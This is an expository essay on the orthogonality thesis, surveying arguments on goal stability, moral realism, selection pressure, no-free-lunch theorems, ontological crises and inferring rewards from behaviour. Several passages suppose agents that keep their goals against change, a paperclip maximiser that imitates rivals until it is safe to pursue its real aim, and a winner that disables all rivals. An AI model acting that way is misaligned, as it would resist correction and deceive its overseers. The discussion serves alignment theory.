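Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, argues that a paperclip maximiser needs some standard of "better" to judge whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It hasn't changed its goal yet, so its standard is still the number of paperclips. If it expects a million paperclips from keeping its goal and a thousand from switching, it keeps its goal.

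An agent has reason to keep its goals because they steer its future actions, even if it isn't attached to them for their own sake. Bostrom suggests that keeping its goals can matter more to a software agent than its survival. For example, a paperclip maximiser may lose little by being deleted if a copy with the same goal carries on.

This test protects only final goals. The agent will change its instrumental goals whenever it learns something relevant. It may also replace parts of its optimizer, as the causal agent in Newcomb's problem would if it could do so before the prediction.

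The test also assumes that U stays fixed over time. Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker violates this assumption because with each step it starts to care about one more future reward. By its present standards that extra concern is a distraction, so it has a reason to change what its later self wants.

### When changing goals pays

Sometimes switching does lead to more U. Bostrom lists four circumstances in which an agent might change its final goals on purpose.

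An agent may want to revise its values to signal that it can be trusted. If potential partners can't trust it, it will miss out on good deals, so it could adopt a final goal of keeping its promises and let the partners inspect its goals.

Other agents may also have preferences about an agent's goals. Häggström imagines that a more powerful AI captures a paperclip maximiser, reads its source code and orders it to value ecosystems instead. If the maximiser refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. If the maximiser obeys, the captor will build and maintain a mountain of 10^17 paperclips. Obeying leads to more paperclips, so the maximiser rewrites its goal. Häggström notes that the threat works on agents that follow causal or evidential decision theory, but apparently not on those that follow functional decision theory, which is partly meant to protect agents from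 blackmail.

An agent can also have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming the kind of agent that acts out of compassion.

The last circumstance is that a utility function takes up memory and processing power. Suppose one clause of a paperclip maximiser's utility function has a 1 in 1,000 chance of affecting a decision, and would then gain the agent the equivalent of 500 paperclips. On average the clause is worth half a paperclip. If storing it uses resources that could have made a whole paperclip, the agent does better to delete it.

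All four changes pass the test, because each one scores better by the old utility function. But they make it harder to predict that an agent's goals will stay fixed, since an agent that lives among other agents may often face offers and threats.

People seem to change their final goals more readily than this. Someone who doesn't much like children may decide to have one, expecting to come to value the child for its own sake. Bostrom suggests that people often let their values drift because they don't know exactly what those values are. Häggström goes further, suggesting that this flexibility may be a symptom of confusion rather than intelligence. An agent without a clear U can't apply the test, so the argument has little bearing on agents whose goals are vague.

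### Beliefs that motivate

The argument so far has assumed that an agent can learn any fact without acquiring a new motive. David Hume held that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act. Believing that it will rain leads a walker to take an umbrella only if the walker also wants to stay dry. On this Humean theory of motivation, believing that kindness is good leads an agent to be kind only if the agent also wants to do good.

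Arbital also uses Hume's distinction between facts and values to explain why the orthogonality thesis doesn't imply that all moralities are equally justified. A paperclip maximiser doesn't disagree with anyone about the value of human life, because its calculations never involve that question. We therefore can't learn from its behaviour whether people matter more than paperclips.

Moral internalism is the view that moral judgements necessarily motivate. In the strong version that Dung discusses in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, anyone who sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something must be motivated to do it. If moral judgements are beliefs, this contradicts Hume. Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis could still be true in any of three ways:

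- An agent could have standing desires strong enough to override any motive that its beliefs supply.
- An agent could be arbitrarily intelligent without acquiring the beliefs that motivate by themselves.
- Someone could build a highly intelligent system that has nothing like human beliefs or desires, and could still make it pursue any final goal.

The first way is the easiest to accept, since people often do things they believe to be wrong. The third is the hardest to assess, because a system with nothing like beliefs or desires might not fit the two-part description of an agent.

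Moral realists, who think that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks of them, can argue against the thesis more directly. To outwit humanity, a paperclip maximiser would have to master calculus, probability and other subjects whose truths nobody can see or touch. That would require general powers of reasoning, and if people discovered moral truths by reasoning, the agent should discover them too. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, yet people have reasoned their way out of some of the instincts it gave them. Parfit's imagined man who doesn't mind pain on future Tuesdays seems irrational because people can see that the day of the week has no bearing on how bad a pain is. A far more intelligent agent should likewise see that paperclips aren't worth pursuing, and if it were fully rational, it would then stop pursuing them.

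The usual reply is that the thesis is only about instrumental reasoning. Bostrom grants that every fully rational agent might understand the moral facts and act on them, but an agent could plan very well without being fully rational in this sense.

Parfit's man shows how much the two can differ. Suppose that on Monday he books a very painful operation for Tuesday to avoid a pinprick on Wednesday. On Tuesday he will want to cancel, because he cares about present pain as anyone would. He can foresee this on Monday, and by Monday's standards cancelling would be a mistake. If someone offered him a pill that stopped him minding pain on Tuesdays at all, the test would favour taking it, so better planning would make his preferences more consistent but also stranger.

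### Müller and Cannon's dilemma

The definition of intelligence in this reply may be too narrow to explain why such an agent would be powerful. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis for "instrumental" intelligence, which only finds ways to achieve given goals. But they argue that a superintelligence beyond human control would need "general" intelligence, which can step back from a task and reconsider it. A chess program that only optimises its moves has no model of anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to realise that it needs electricity, or that it could win by killing its opponent. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out orders, with a general, who may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. An agent that can reason this broadly should also be able to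 ask whether winning at chess matters.

Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with an imaginary successor to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. People who worry about AI expect it to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, but not that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary. One could defend it by claiming that intelligent agents can't reflect on their goals, that they can but don't, that they reflect but never revise them, or that they revise them but don't act on the result. Müller and Cannon reply that humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the result.

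Häggström argues that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, since by definition it can do whatever people can. It would also act on any revised goals, because an AI's goals are what it acts to achieve. Häggström thinks it would sometimes reflect on its final goals, though how often is unclear. But it would rarely change them, because it would judge any new goal by its existing ones.

Häggström also distinguishes being able to consider a thought from being able to conclude that it is true. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to conclude, for example, that the moon is made of green cheese. To an agent that cares only about winning at Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins, so the claim that killing everyone has negative utility is false by its standards if the number of wins stays the same. We could instead give the claim a meaning that doesn't depend on the agent's goals,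 such as that killing everyone would break more of the Ten Commandments. The agent could then accept the claim and still act as before.

This is a good answer to the charge that the line is arbitrary. The agent has a reason to think about its power supply, because a power cut would make it lose games, but it has no similar reason to value anything above winning. The answer is less convincing against moral realism, as Häggström recognises. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why a superintelligent paperclip maximiser couldn't broaden its narrow view and adopt a worthier goal. Häggström replied that an agent that did so would never have had paperclips as its final goal, only something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal". In the 2021 paper, Häggström admits that this reply is partly circular, because it assumes stable final goals are possible.

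Morality would correct the agent's values only if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and any such agent that knows them will act on them. Häggström calls this combination of claims the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of it, but doesn't rule it out.

Dung cites a 2020 survey in which 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the same people answered both questions, between 7 and 41 per cent favour both views. The figure would be 27 per cent if the two views were independent, but Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the actual figure is probably lower. Many internalists hold only a weaker view, on which moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, but can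 be outweighed by other motives.

Even if strong internalism is true, a superintelligence might not be good. An amoralist is someone who could teach ethics expertly but feels no pull to act on it. According to Dung, strong internalists usually accept that amoralists could exist, but deny that an amoralist's statements about right and wrong are sincere moral judgements. A superintelligence could likewise say that killing is wrong and then kill everyone to make paperclips, and strong internalism would imply only that its statement was not a sincere moral judgement.

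This reply succeeds if internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. A realist could instead claim that fully understanding a moral truth changes a mind's motives. But an agent without that understanding might still predict everything that people will say about morality, and the realist would have to explain why it couldn't plan as well as an agent that had it.

Dung argues that to refute the thesis, one would have to show that an agent needs particular final goals to have or learn certain abilities. The philosopher Peter Railton comes close to this when he suggests, partly from evidence of cognitive deficits in psychopaths, that sensitivity to evidence and sensitivity to moral considerations may develop together. If so, builders of intelligent machines would tend to produce moral ones, though an amoral one would still be possible.

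### When agents compete

An agent that never changes its goals can still lose influence to agents with different ones. Gandhi could refuse every pill that would make him want to kill and still have little influence on a world where murderers outlive him. The argument for stability is about what a single agent would choose. Selection changes which goals are common in a population, even if no agent changes its own.

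The philosopher Nick Land argues that selection has a direction. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), an online essay that builds on his work, explains his view that selection turns drives such as self-preservation and acquiring resources into ends in themselves, not just tools for reaching arbitrary goals. In this view, intelligence is the highest end because it improves all the others.

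Land also has a version of the Gandhi example, which a commenter quotes under *Book review xenosystems*, a review of Land's writing. In it, a pill would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent but might change his values in ways he couldn't foresee without taking it. Land regards refusing as self-defeating, because it means trusting something more than intelligence as a guide to what is right. The commenter objects that Gandhi has other options, such as looking for a safer way to become more intelligent. A reply points out that the pill stands for thinking itself, which in practice does change people's values.

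The example shows a limit of the stability argument, since an agent can't be sure what a more intelligent successor will want. But it can weigh the risk. Suppose that a more intelligent Gandhi would save 1,000 extra lives if his values stayed the same and cause 9,000 extra deaths if they changed. He should then take the pill only if the chance of his values changing is below 10 per cent.

The 2026 essay concedes that a brilliant paperclip maximiser could exist but argues that it would struggle to last. It doesn't predict that intelligent agents will become moral. The maximiser would have to keep its concept of a paperclip meaningful as its understanding of physics changed, resist modifications that would make its motives more adaptive, and defend itself against rivals that aim directly at becoming more capable. All this takes resources, and even a small disadvantage adds up over a long competition.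 If two kinds of agent start out equally common and one grows 1 per cent faster per generation, it will outnumber the other by about 21,000 to one after 1,000 generations.

A paperclip maximiser could avoid much of this disadvantage by copying its rivals, putting everything into growth and intelligence while it had competitors and starting to make paperclips only when it was safe. Selection acts on what agents do, so until then it would not favour an agent that valued intelligence for its own sake over the maximiser. The essay responds that an agent's motives must also hold up as it reflects and its picture of the world changes. That may be true, but an agent that values intelligence has the same problem. There are many ways to be more intelligent, so it too would have to decide what its goal meant as its concepts changed.

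The dispute therefore turns on how much extra effort it takes to keep a narrow goal, which the essay doesn't measure. It does list evidence that would count against its thesis, such as AI models that keep their literal training targets as their concepts change, or agents with narrow goals that regularly beat agents that pursue intelligence.

One commenter doubts that competition favours intelligence, arguing that ants do very well because they fit their surroundings. The commenter suggests that simple digital agents that could copy themselves using almost no resources, and adopt each other's useful tricks, might beat much cleverer ones by being fast, numerous and varied. Someone replied that ants aren't competing with people for control of the future, and that people could change the ants' environment faster than ants could adapt.

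Competition might also end if an agent with a foolish goal won once, disabled all its rivals and prevented any further change. The essay treats this as the strongest objection to its argument, and answers that the winner would still need intelligence to repair itself, police its descendants and prepare for unfamiliar threats. But this only explains why the winner would have reason to stay intelligent, and doesn't explain why it would value intelligence more than paperclips.

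Häggström, following a suggestion by Armstrong, pictures an agent's goal as a point that can move through the space of possible goals, and asks where it could stop. If the stability argument is right, it could stop almost anywhere. If the Moral Realism Tall Order is true, it could stop only at the true morality. On Land's view, it could stop only at the pursuit of more intelligence. There could also be a few stopping points, or none.

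The selection argument is about which goals last, so it doesn't contradict the weak form of the orthogonality thesis. But if keeping a narrow goal does add difficulty for an agent, the strong form is false even when the agent has no competitors.

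## Pairings that fail or cost more

The effort of keeping a narrow goal is only one possible source of extra difficulty in pairing a utility function with an optimizer. Some goals are too complex to store or impossible to achieve, and some optimizers suit one utility function much better than another. Such cases count against the weak form of the orthogonality thesis if they show that there is a tractable goal that no highly intelligent agent could pursue, and against the strong form if such an agent could exist but would face difficulty beyond that of achieving the goal.

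### Goals that are too complex, too hard or contradictory

Suppose a goal labels each of a billion possible outcomes good or bad, with no pattern. Storing the labels takes a billion bits, and an agent with one megabyte of memory can store only about eight million, so it can't hold this goal. This doesn't refute the weak form of the orthogonality thesis, which is about highly intelligent agents, because they can have much larger memories.

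Even a large agent might find a complex goal harder to pursue than a simple one. In the comments on Arbital, Christiano considers a system that devotes only a billionth of its storage to its goal. If it has a trillion bits, the goal takes up a thousand, and no part smaller than a thousand bits can hold a copy of it. If those small parts have to work differently for different goals, complex goals will take at least slightly more effort to pursue. An agent could store a pointer to the goal instead, such as "whatever is written in the envelope over there". But if the pointer is longer than the simplest goal, some extra effort remains. This is an objection only to the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, and a weak one unless the extra effort grows with the size of the agent.

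Other goals are easy to store but hopeless to pursue. Arbital's example is to make the SHA-512 hash of the universe's quantum state equal zero as often as possible. SHA-512 turns any data into a 512-bit number, and the only known way to find an input that yields zero is to keep trying inputs, each with a chance of about 1 in 10^154. An agent could have this goal and look for ways to achieve it, but it would make no progress. Both forms of the thesis cover only tractable goals, so this goal isn't an exception to either.

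A contradictory goal, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, gives every possible outcome the same utility. Any action therefore maximises the agent's utility, and the agent has no reason to choose one over another. Circular preferences can't be represented by a utility function at all. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the function would need U(A) > U(B) > U(C) > U(A), which no numbers satisfy.

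One commenter on Arbital uses circular preferences to ask what the thesis covers. If it covers every goal we can't yet rule out, there are probably more exceptions to discover, but if it covers only the goals powerful agents can have, it is true by definition. Yudkowsky answers that arguments based on the thesis still work without circular preferences, since a friendly agent and a paperclip maximiser should both still be possible. This defends those two examples well, but it leaves "almost any goal" without a clear boundary.

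Even "make as many paperclips as possible" can fail if the agent has the wrong kind of beliefs. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, considers agents like AIXI, whose hypotheses about the world include every computable function. If the utility function is unbounded, the expected utility of every policy is undefined, because payoffs can grow faster than probabilities shrink. Suppose hypothesis n has a probability of 1/2^n and predicts that an action will lead to 4^n paperclips. That hypothesis adds 2^n to the action's expected utility, so the sum over all the hypotheses grows without limit.

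A bounded utility function avoids this problem. If n paperclips are worth 1 − 1/(n + 1), more paperclips are always better, but expected utility can't exceed 1. Wyeth and Hutter's version of AIXI already excludes unbounded functions because it requires utility to be continuous. But the bound changes the goal. The bounded agent prefers ten paperclips for certain, worth about 0.91, to a 50 per cent chance of a million, worth about 0.5. The original, unbounded goal can't be combined with AIXI's beliefs, though an agent that considers only a finite list of hypotheses, each with a finite payoff, could still have it. De Blanc admits that one of the proof's assumptions may not be very plausible.

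### Goals that refer to the agent

A goal can also specify how the agent must think. Arbital mentions the goal of making paperclips for some final reason other than valuing paperclips. A simpler case is a utility function that equals 1 if the agent chooses without any search and 0 if it searches. The exhaustive optimizer from the five squares always scores 0 because it chooses by searching. Bostrom describes a similar case, an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid.

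These are real exceptions to the claim that any utility function can go with any optimizer, because the utility depends on the optimizer. Arbital accepts them and restricts the thesis to goals that are about results and don't require a particular method. This barely weakens the thesis, since a goal such as making paperclips doesn't specify how to choose.

Goals that refer to the agent also complicate the idea that its utility function is part of its code. Suppose two computers run the same program, which tries to gain as many resources as possible for itself. If there is only one gold bar, each computer tries to get it. As functions from outcomes to numbers, their utility functions rank the first computer having the bar and the second having it in opposite orders, although their code is identical. The code contains a term that means "me", which refers to a different machine in each case.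 The same is true of two copies of Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker, because each seeks only the reward in its own observations.

Both computers may be better described as having the same function of an outcome and a self, which gives a utility function over outcomes only once the self is fixed. No pairing fails on either description, so this case counts against neither form of the thesis. But it does mean that copying an agent's code doesn't always copy its utility function. Unlike a paperclip maximiser, an agent that wants resources for itself gets nothing from its copy's success.

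### Optimizers that accept only some goals

AIXI-tl, the limited version of AIXI, can only have a utility function defined over its inputs. It can't be given the goal of filling its surroundings with huge diamonds, because diamonds are arrangements of carbon in the world, not patterns in its inputs. One such design doesn't undermine the orthogonality thesis, but it would be a problem if every practical design had the same limitation.

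Christiano takes seriously the possibility that optimising sensory signals is a core feature of useful algorithms, and that redirecting those algorithms towards anything else takes a constant share of an agent's resources. If that share were a tenth, the agent would never be more than 90 per cent efficient, however sophisticated it became. The strong form would then be false and the weak form true.

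According to Arbital, Christiano also gives significant probability to a worse case, in which only some tractable goals can remain stable in powerful agents with limited computing power. That would refute the weak form for any agent that could really exist. Christiano thinks human values are much more likely than paperclips to fail this way, so most plausible failures of the thesis would be bad for humanity.

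The best reply is that evolution has already produced agents that care about more than their inputs. People buy life insurance to benefit their families after they die, when they will have no inputs. De Blanc also observes, in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), that humans and other animals rely only partly on reinforcement. These examples show that a physical agent can have goals about the world, but not that it can have them without extra resources.

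### No free lunch

An optimizer that can accept every goal may still be much better at some than at others. Suppose there are two options, left and right, and each has a utility of 0 or 1, which allows four utility functions. Two search methods each have time to check only one option, and one checks the left while the other checks the right.

| Utility of left | Utility of right | Left-first finds | Right-first finds |
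|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | **Average** | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Right-first does better in the second row and pays for it in the third. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, prove that this happens with any finite number of options and scores. For any two search methods a and b, and any number of looks m,

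Σ P(scores found | f, m, a) = Σ P(scores found | f, m, b)

where each sum runs over every possible objective function f. A cleverer method can't escape this, because across all possible functions the scores it has seen carry no information about the rest. If the left option scores 1, for example, the right option scores 1 under one of the two remaining functions and 0 under the other. Even a method that tries to find low scores will, on average, find high ones just as well as a method that tries to find high ones.

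The theorem assumes that a method learns about the objective only by checking scores, so it doesn't cover methods such as branch and bound, which use the known structure of a problem to discard many options without checking them. It also counts only the different options checked and ignores running time.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, stresses that the theorem doesn't claim that all objectives are equally likely in practice. A method's chance of getting a particular result is

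Σ P(result | f, method) × P(f)

The first factor depends only on the method and the second only on the problems it is applied to, so good performance requires a match between them. Choosing a method well requires knowing which objectives are more likely, not just that some are. Right-first, for example, is the better choice only for someone who knows that the second row is more likely than the third.

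None of this affects the weak form, since any of these methods can run on any objective. The theorem rules out a single blind search method that is better than the others for every goal, but the strong form doesn't require one, because each goal can have its own optimizer.

The averages also give most of their weight to goals that nobody could pursue efficiently. If each option scores 0 or 1, fewer than one function in 500 has a description even ten bits shorter than a full list of its scores. The rest are almost patternless, like the hash goal. Igel and Toussaint explain in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that, when all functions in a set are equally likely, the result holds only if shuffling the scores among the options always gives a function in the set. Few sets have this property. With four options that each score 0 or 1, only 32 of the 65,536 possible sets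 of functions do. Igel and Toussaint add that the problems people want to solve are unlikely to form such a set.

An intelligent agent also has a world model, so it doesn't have to search blindly. If it knows what each action leads to, it can use that knowledge to make either paperclips or staples. Changing its utility function changes which results it looks for, but what it knows about how metal bends still applies.

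### The best program for a limited machine

Real agents also have to decide how long to think. A program that searched every line of play to the end of the game could choose perfect chess moves, but it would run out of time long before its first one. In 1995, Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, proposed judging programs by how well they do on the machine that has to run them. An agent is bounded-optimal if its program is

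argmax over programs l that machine M can run, of V(l, M, E)

where V is the expected utility of what happens when machine M runs program l in the environments E. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold at most 2^67,108,864 different programs. That number is enormous but finite, so at least one of them must have the best expected results at tournament chess.

Russell and Subramanian illustrate this with three decision rules. Rule 1 takes 2 seconds and gives an answer worth 0.2, rule 2 takes 5 seconds and gives one worth 0.5, and rule 3 takes 7 seconds and gives one worth 0.7. They treat deadlines and penalties for delay as part of the utility function. The table shows the best program for several utility functions that assign the same values to the answers but treat time differently.

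| How the utility function treats time | Best program |
|---|---|
| Answers count only within 4 seconds | rule 1 |
| Answers count only within 6 seconds | rule 2 |
| Answers count only within 8 seconds | rule 3 |
| Each second costs 0.05 | rule 3 |
| Each second costs 0.15, and the agent must answer | rule 1 |
| The deadline is equally likely to fall at any time from 0 to 10 seconds | rule 1 and then rule 2 (or rule 2 alone) |

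In the last case, the best programs have an expected utility of 0.25, compared with 0.21 for rule 3. A program that suits one row can do much worse in another. For example, with a deadline of 6 seconds, rule 3 has an expected utility of 0.

The best program for a utility function may not contain that function. Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function as external to the agent. It defines the designer's problem, and the agent may represent it internally but doesn't have to. Rule 1 can be the best program for a 4-second deadline without representing the deadline. A designer who changed the deadline to 8 seconds would have to replace the program, because it contains no deadline setting to edit.

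This counts against the idea that one can swap utility functions without any loss while keeping the same optimizer. It is compatible with the weak form, because every utility function still has a best program, and with Arbital's version of the strong form, which allows a new program for each goal. It is more of a problem for Taylor's version, which adds separate code lengths for intelligence and goal. If the best way of thinking changes with the goal, the code for intelligence isn't the same for every agent.

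Russell and Subramanian's best reply is a universal program that runs, in turn, the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on. Suppose a program designed for one utility function would answer after t seconds. The first deadline in the series that is at least t is less than 2t, and the runs up to and including that one take less than 4t in total. So on a machine four times as fast, the universal program has an answer at least as good by time t. If delay lowers utility, the program also needs a criterion for when an answer is good enough to stop.

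A general-purpose optimizer can therefore lose no more than a constant factor in efficiency, at least for utility functions that differ only in how they treat time. But a factor of four is far from the 95 per cent efficiency that Yudkowsky suggested, and the proof doesn't cover agents that disagree about which answers are good.

### Values that change as an agent learns

Jessica Taylor's obliqueness thesis claims that agents tend to change their values as they become more intelligent, but don't all end up with the same ones. It rejects both the strong form of the orthogonality thesis and the opposite view, which Taylor calls the diagonality thesis, that final goals converge to a single point as intelligence increases. Taylor also denies that agents divide neatly into beliefs that converge and values that stay fixed. Taylor's rough guess is that values lie three degrees away from the diagonal,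 though Taylor isn't sure what question it would be an answer to.

One of Taylor's arguments is that agents with limited intelligence don't start out with coherent utilities. They have to rely on shortcuts, so their preferences may be inconsistent, which can cost them money. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might start with C, pay a dollar to swap it for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C. It ends up back with C and three dollars poorer. More intelligent agents will tend to notice such losses and become more coherent, so intelligence and values aren't independent. Taylor concludes that the strong form of the orthogonality thesis is false and the weak form is in doubt.

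The best reply is that coherence limits the form of an agent's preferences but hardly limits their content. Wanting paperclips and wanting staples can be equally coherent. To break its cycle, an agent must give up one of the three preferences, and which one it gives up determines whether it ranks A, B or C highest. Intelligence gives it a reason to give one up but doesn't determine which. An agent with low intelligence can also be coherent, as the hill climber on the five squares is, since it has a coherent utility function but searches badly. The argument is more convincing against the assumption that an agent will keep the same values as it grows from a simple system into an intelligent one.

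#### Logical induction

Another of Taylor's arguments concerns a model of how an agent with limited time could reason about mathematics. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove or disprove them. The probabilities work like prices in a market where a share in a statement pays a dollar if the statement is true, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50 per cent. The algorithm sets prices so that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

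Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the probability of every statement converges. The limit is 1 for provable statements, 0 for disprovable ones, and strictly between 0 and 1 for statements that are neither.

A reasoner's probabilities for the last group, the undecidable statements, can change as it thinks. This makes the group a less stable place for values than it looks, even though proof doesn't determine the answers and different reasoners can settle on different ones. Suppose a reasoner gives one undecidable statement a probability of 0.7 and another 0.6, then learns that they can't both be true. The two probabilities should now add up to at most 1, so at least one must fall, although the reasoner has neither proved nor disproved either statement. It is also hard to know in advance which statements are undecidable. Taylor concludes that a logical inductor doesn't split into a part that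 converges on the same answers for everyone and a part that thinking doesn't change. If an agent represented utility by terms in the same mathematical language, its judgements about utility would change in the same way.

An agent doesn't have to store its utility function in the logical inductor, however. It could keep a fixed rule for counting paperclips and use the inductor only to predict how many each action will produce, so that learning would change its predictions but not the rule. Taylor doubts that this separation is realistic, partly because a change in utility can offset a change in belief and leave behaviour the same. Garrabrant and colleagues also state that their algorithm is impractical and doesn't make decisions, so it is limited evidence about agents that do. The argument doesn't count against the weak form, and it is a reason to doubt the strong form mainly for agents that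 work out their values by the same reasoning as their beliefs.

#### Goals that reuse what the agent knows

Some goals may also fit some minds better than others because they reuse concepts that those minds already have. The agent in the earlier example has a million bits of code for intelligence and a thousand-bit goal. If the code for intelligence already contains 600 bits' worth of the concepts that the goal requires, the agent needs only about 1,000,400 bits instead of 1,001,000.

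This breaks Taylor's sum for the strong form, but it saves only 0.06 per cent of the code, so it would hardly make the agent more efficient. It could have a much larger effect on which agents are likely to exist. If a process produced programs at random, and each extra bit halved a program's probability as in AIXI's prior, saving 600 bits would make an agent 2^600 times as likely.

#### Ontological crises

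Learning can also replace the concepts in which a goal is written. De Blanc imagines an agent that has learned classical physics and wants to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts a quantum theory in which atoms are not basic or clearly defined objects, its utility function may no longer apply to anything in its world model. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is an agent's account of what exists and what states the world can be in.

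De Blanc's solution is to translate the new states into the old ones. If U scores states in the old ontology and φ maps each new state to a probability distribution over old states, the new utility function is

U_new(s) = expected value of U(φ(s))

The map φ should make the two models as interchangeable as possible. De Blanc's program looks for φ and a second map in the other direction that let each model predict the other's movements and observations most accurately.

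In one test, an agent believes it is in a four-square corridor and wants to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The best translation the program found in ten runs matched each end of the old corridor to the same end of the new one, and treated the new middle square as a roughly equal mix of the two old middle squares. The new utility function was 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else, as most people would expect.

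The method works less well for other goals. If the agent had wanted to stand on the second square from the left, the same translation would give a utility of 1 to the new second square and about 0.5 to the middle one. The agent would now count the middle square as a partial success, which its old goal did not allow. De Blanc presents the method as an ad hoc beginning. It works only for models with a finite number of states, and the computation is too slow for large ones.

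AIXI avoids these crises because its utility depends only on its inputs, which stay the same when its theories change. De Blanc considers this unsatisfactory because people who build agents usually want changes in the world, and an agent may learn to manipulate any signal that represents those changes.

Taylor uses ontological crises to argue that an agent's values are correlated with its intelligence. More intelligent agents tend to have more realistic ontologies, and their values have to change to fit those ontologies. Taylor knows of no satisfactory way to translate an old utility function into a new ontology, and suspects that even paperclips become a less natural thing to care about as an agent's understanding goes beyond the human level. This counts against the strong form if translation takes extra work or distorts the goal, but would count against the weak form only if some tractable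 goal had no adequate translation.

A better theory usually explains the familiar objects that ordinary goals refer to, rather than showing that they don't exist. Quantum physics changed what people believe paperclips consist of, but factories still make them. A designer could also write the goal in the most accurate ontology available, or follow de Blanc's suggestion of translating it into many possible ontologies before switching the agent on. Either approach would make later crises less likely, though someone would still have to choose the translation.

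A goal whose object doesn't exist is harder to rescue. One commenter on Arbital asks about an agent that wants to maximise phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning things released. Yudkowsky replies that this case has the same answer as paperclips, but an agent that learns modern chemistry will find paperclips in its new ontology and no phlogiston. This discovery doesn't settle what the agent should do next. It could conclude that no outcome contains any phlogiston and become as indifferent as the agent with the contradictory apples, or it could decide that "phlogiston" had really meant the capacity to burn and start stockpiling fuel.

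## Whether behaviour reveals which part is which

If almost any utility function can go with almost any optimizer, many different pairs can produce the same behaviour, and an observer may be unable to tell them apart. For example, the agent that stays on square 2 of the five squares may be the hill climber with utility function A, which stops there because neither neighbour scores higher. It may instead search perfectly and have a utility function that scores square 2 highest. Or it may be a "hill descender" with utility function B, which moves to its lowest-scoring neighbour and stops when neither neighbour scores lower than its own square. Under B the first three squares score 7, 6 and 8, so it stays on square 2.

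Any of these descriptions is enough to predict what the agent will do from there, but helping the agent by carrying it to the square it values most requires knowing which description is correct.

| Optimizer | Utilities of squares 1 to 5 | What a helper should do |
|---|---|---|
| Hill climber | 3, 4, 2, 5, 9 | carry it to square 5 |
| Exhaustive optimizer | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | leave it on square 2 |
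| Hill descender | 7, 6, 8, 5, 1 | carry it to square 3 |

Watching the agent start on other squares helps a little. If it walks from square 3 to square 5, it can't be a perfect searcher that likes square 2 best. But it could be a perfect searcher that dislikes walking. Suppose the squares are worth 0, 2, 0, 0 and 4 to it, and it loses 1 for each step. It then stays on square 2, because walking to square 5 would gain it 2 but lose it 3. From every other square, it also makes the same moves as the hill climber, and so does the hill descender with B. An observer could watch the agent from all five starting points and still not know which of the three it is.

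### Every reward function fits every policy

Armstrong and Mindermann consider an observer who already knows the environment and a person's entire policy π. Watching the person longer can't teach this observer anything, because they can already predict every action. But they still don't know the planner p and the reward function R behind the policy. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy if p(R) = π.

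Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. With this planner, the reward function could favour paperclips, penalise them or ignore them, and the policy would be the same. The policy therefore places no limit on the reward function, and it rules out only planners that do not produce it for any reward function.

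This ignorance can be costly for a helper. The regret of a policy under R is the amount by which its expected reward falls short of the best achievable. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues about corrupted reward signals, which gives, for any policy π that the helper might follow,

max over R of Regret(π, R) ≥ ½ × (the largest regret that any policy has under any R)

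For example, suppose a helper must hand someone one of two boxes, and each box could be worth anything from −1 to 1 to that person. The largest possible regret is 2, when the helper hands over a box worth −1 and the other is worth 1. Choosing by a fair coin toss reduces the worst expected regret to 1, and no other rule does better. The bound shows that knowing someone's whole policy doesn't, by itself, let a helper rule out the worst reward function, but it doesn't show that this function is likely.

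### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

A planner that ignores its input looks like a cheat, and the natural response is to prefer simpler explanations. Theorists often escape no-free-lunch results in this way. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. They find three "degenerate" pairs that fit any policy π and are also very simple:

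- **An indifferent planner with zero reward.** The planner always returns π, and the reward function assigns 0 to everything. On this account the person has habits but no values.
- **A greedy planner with a reward for doing what π does.** The reward is 1 for the action that π takes and 0 for any other, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. The person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do.
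- **An anti-greedy planner with the opposite reward.** The reward is −1 for the action that π takes and 0 for any other, and the planner picks the lowest. The person always does what they least want to do.

Adding an instruction to apply the planner to the reward function turns a program for any compatible pair into a program for π, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than π. The degenerate pairs consist of π and a few extra lines, so they can't be much more complex than π. If π takes a million bits and each of these additions takes at most 100, every compatible pair needs at least 999,900 bits and each degenerate pair at most 1,000,100.

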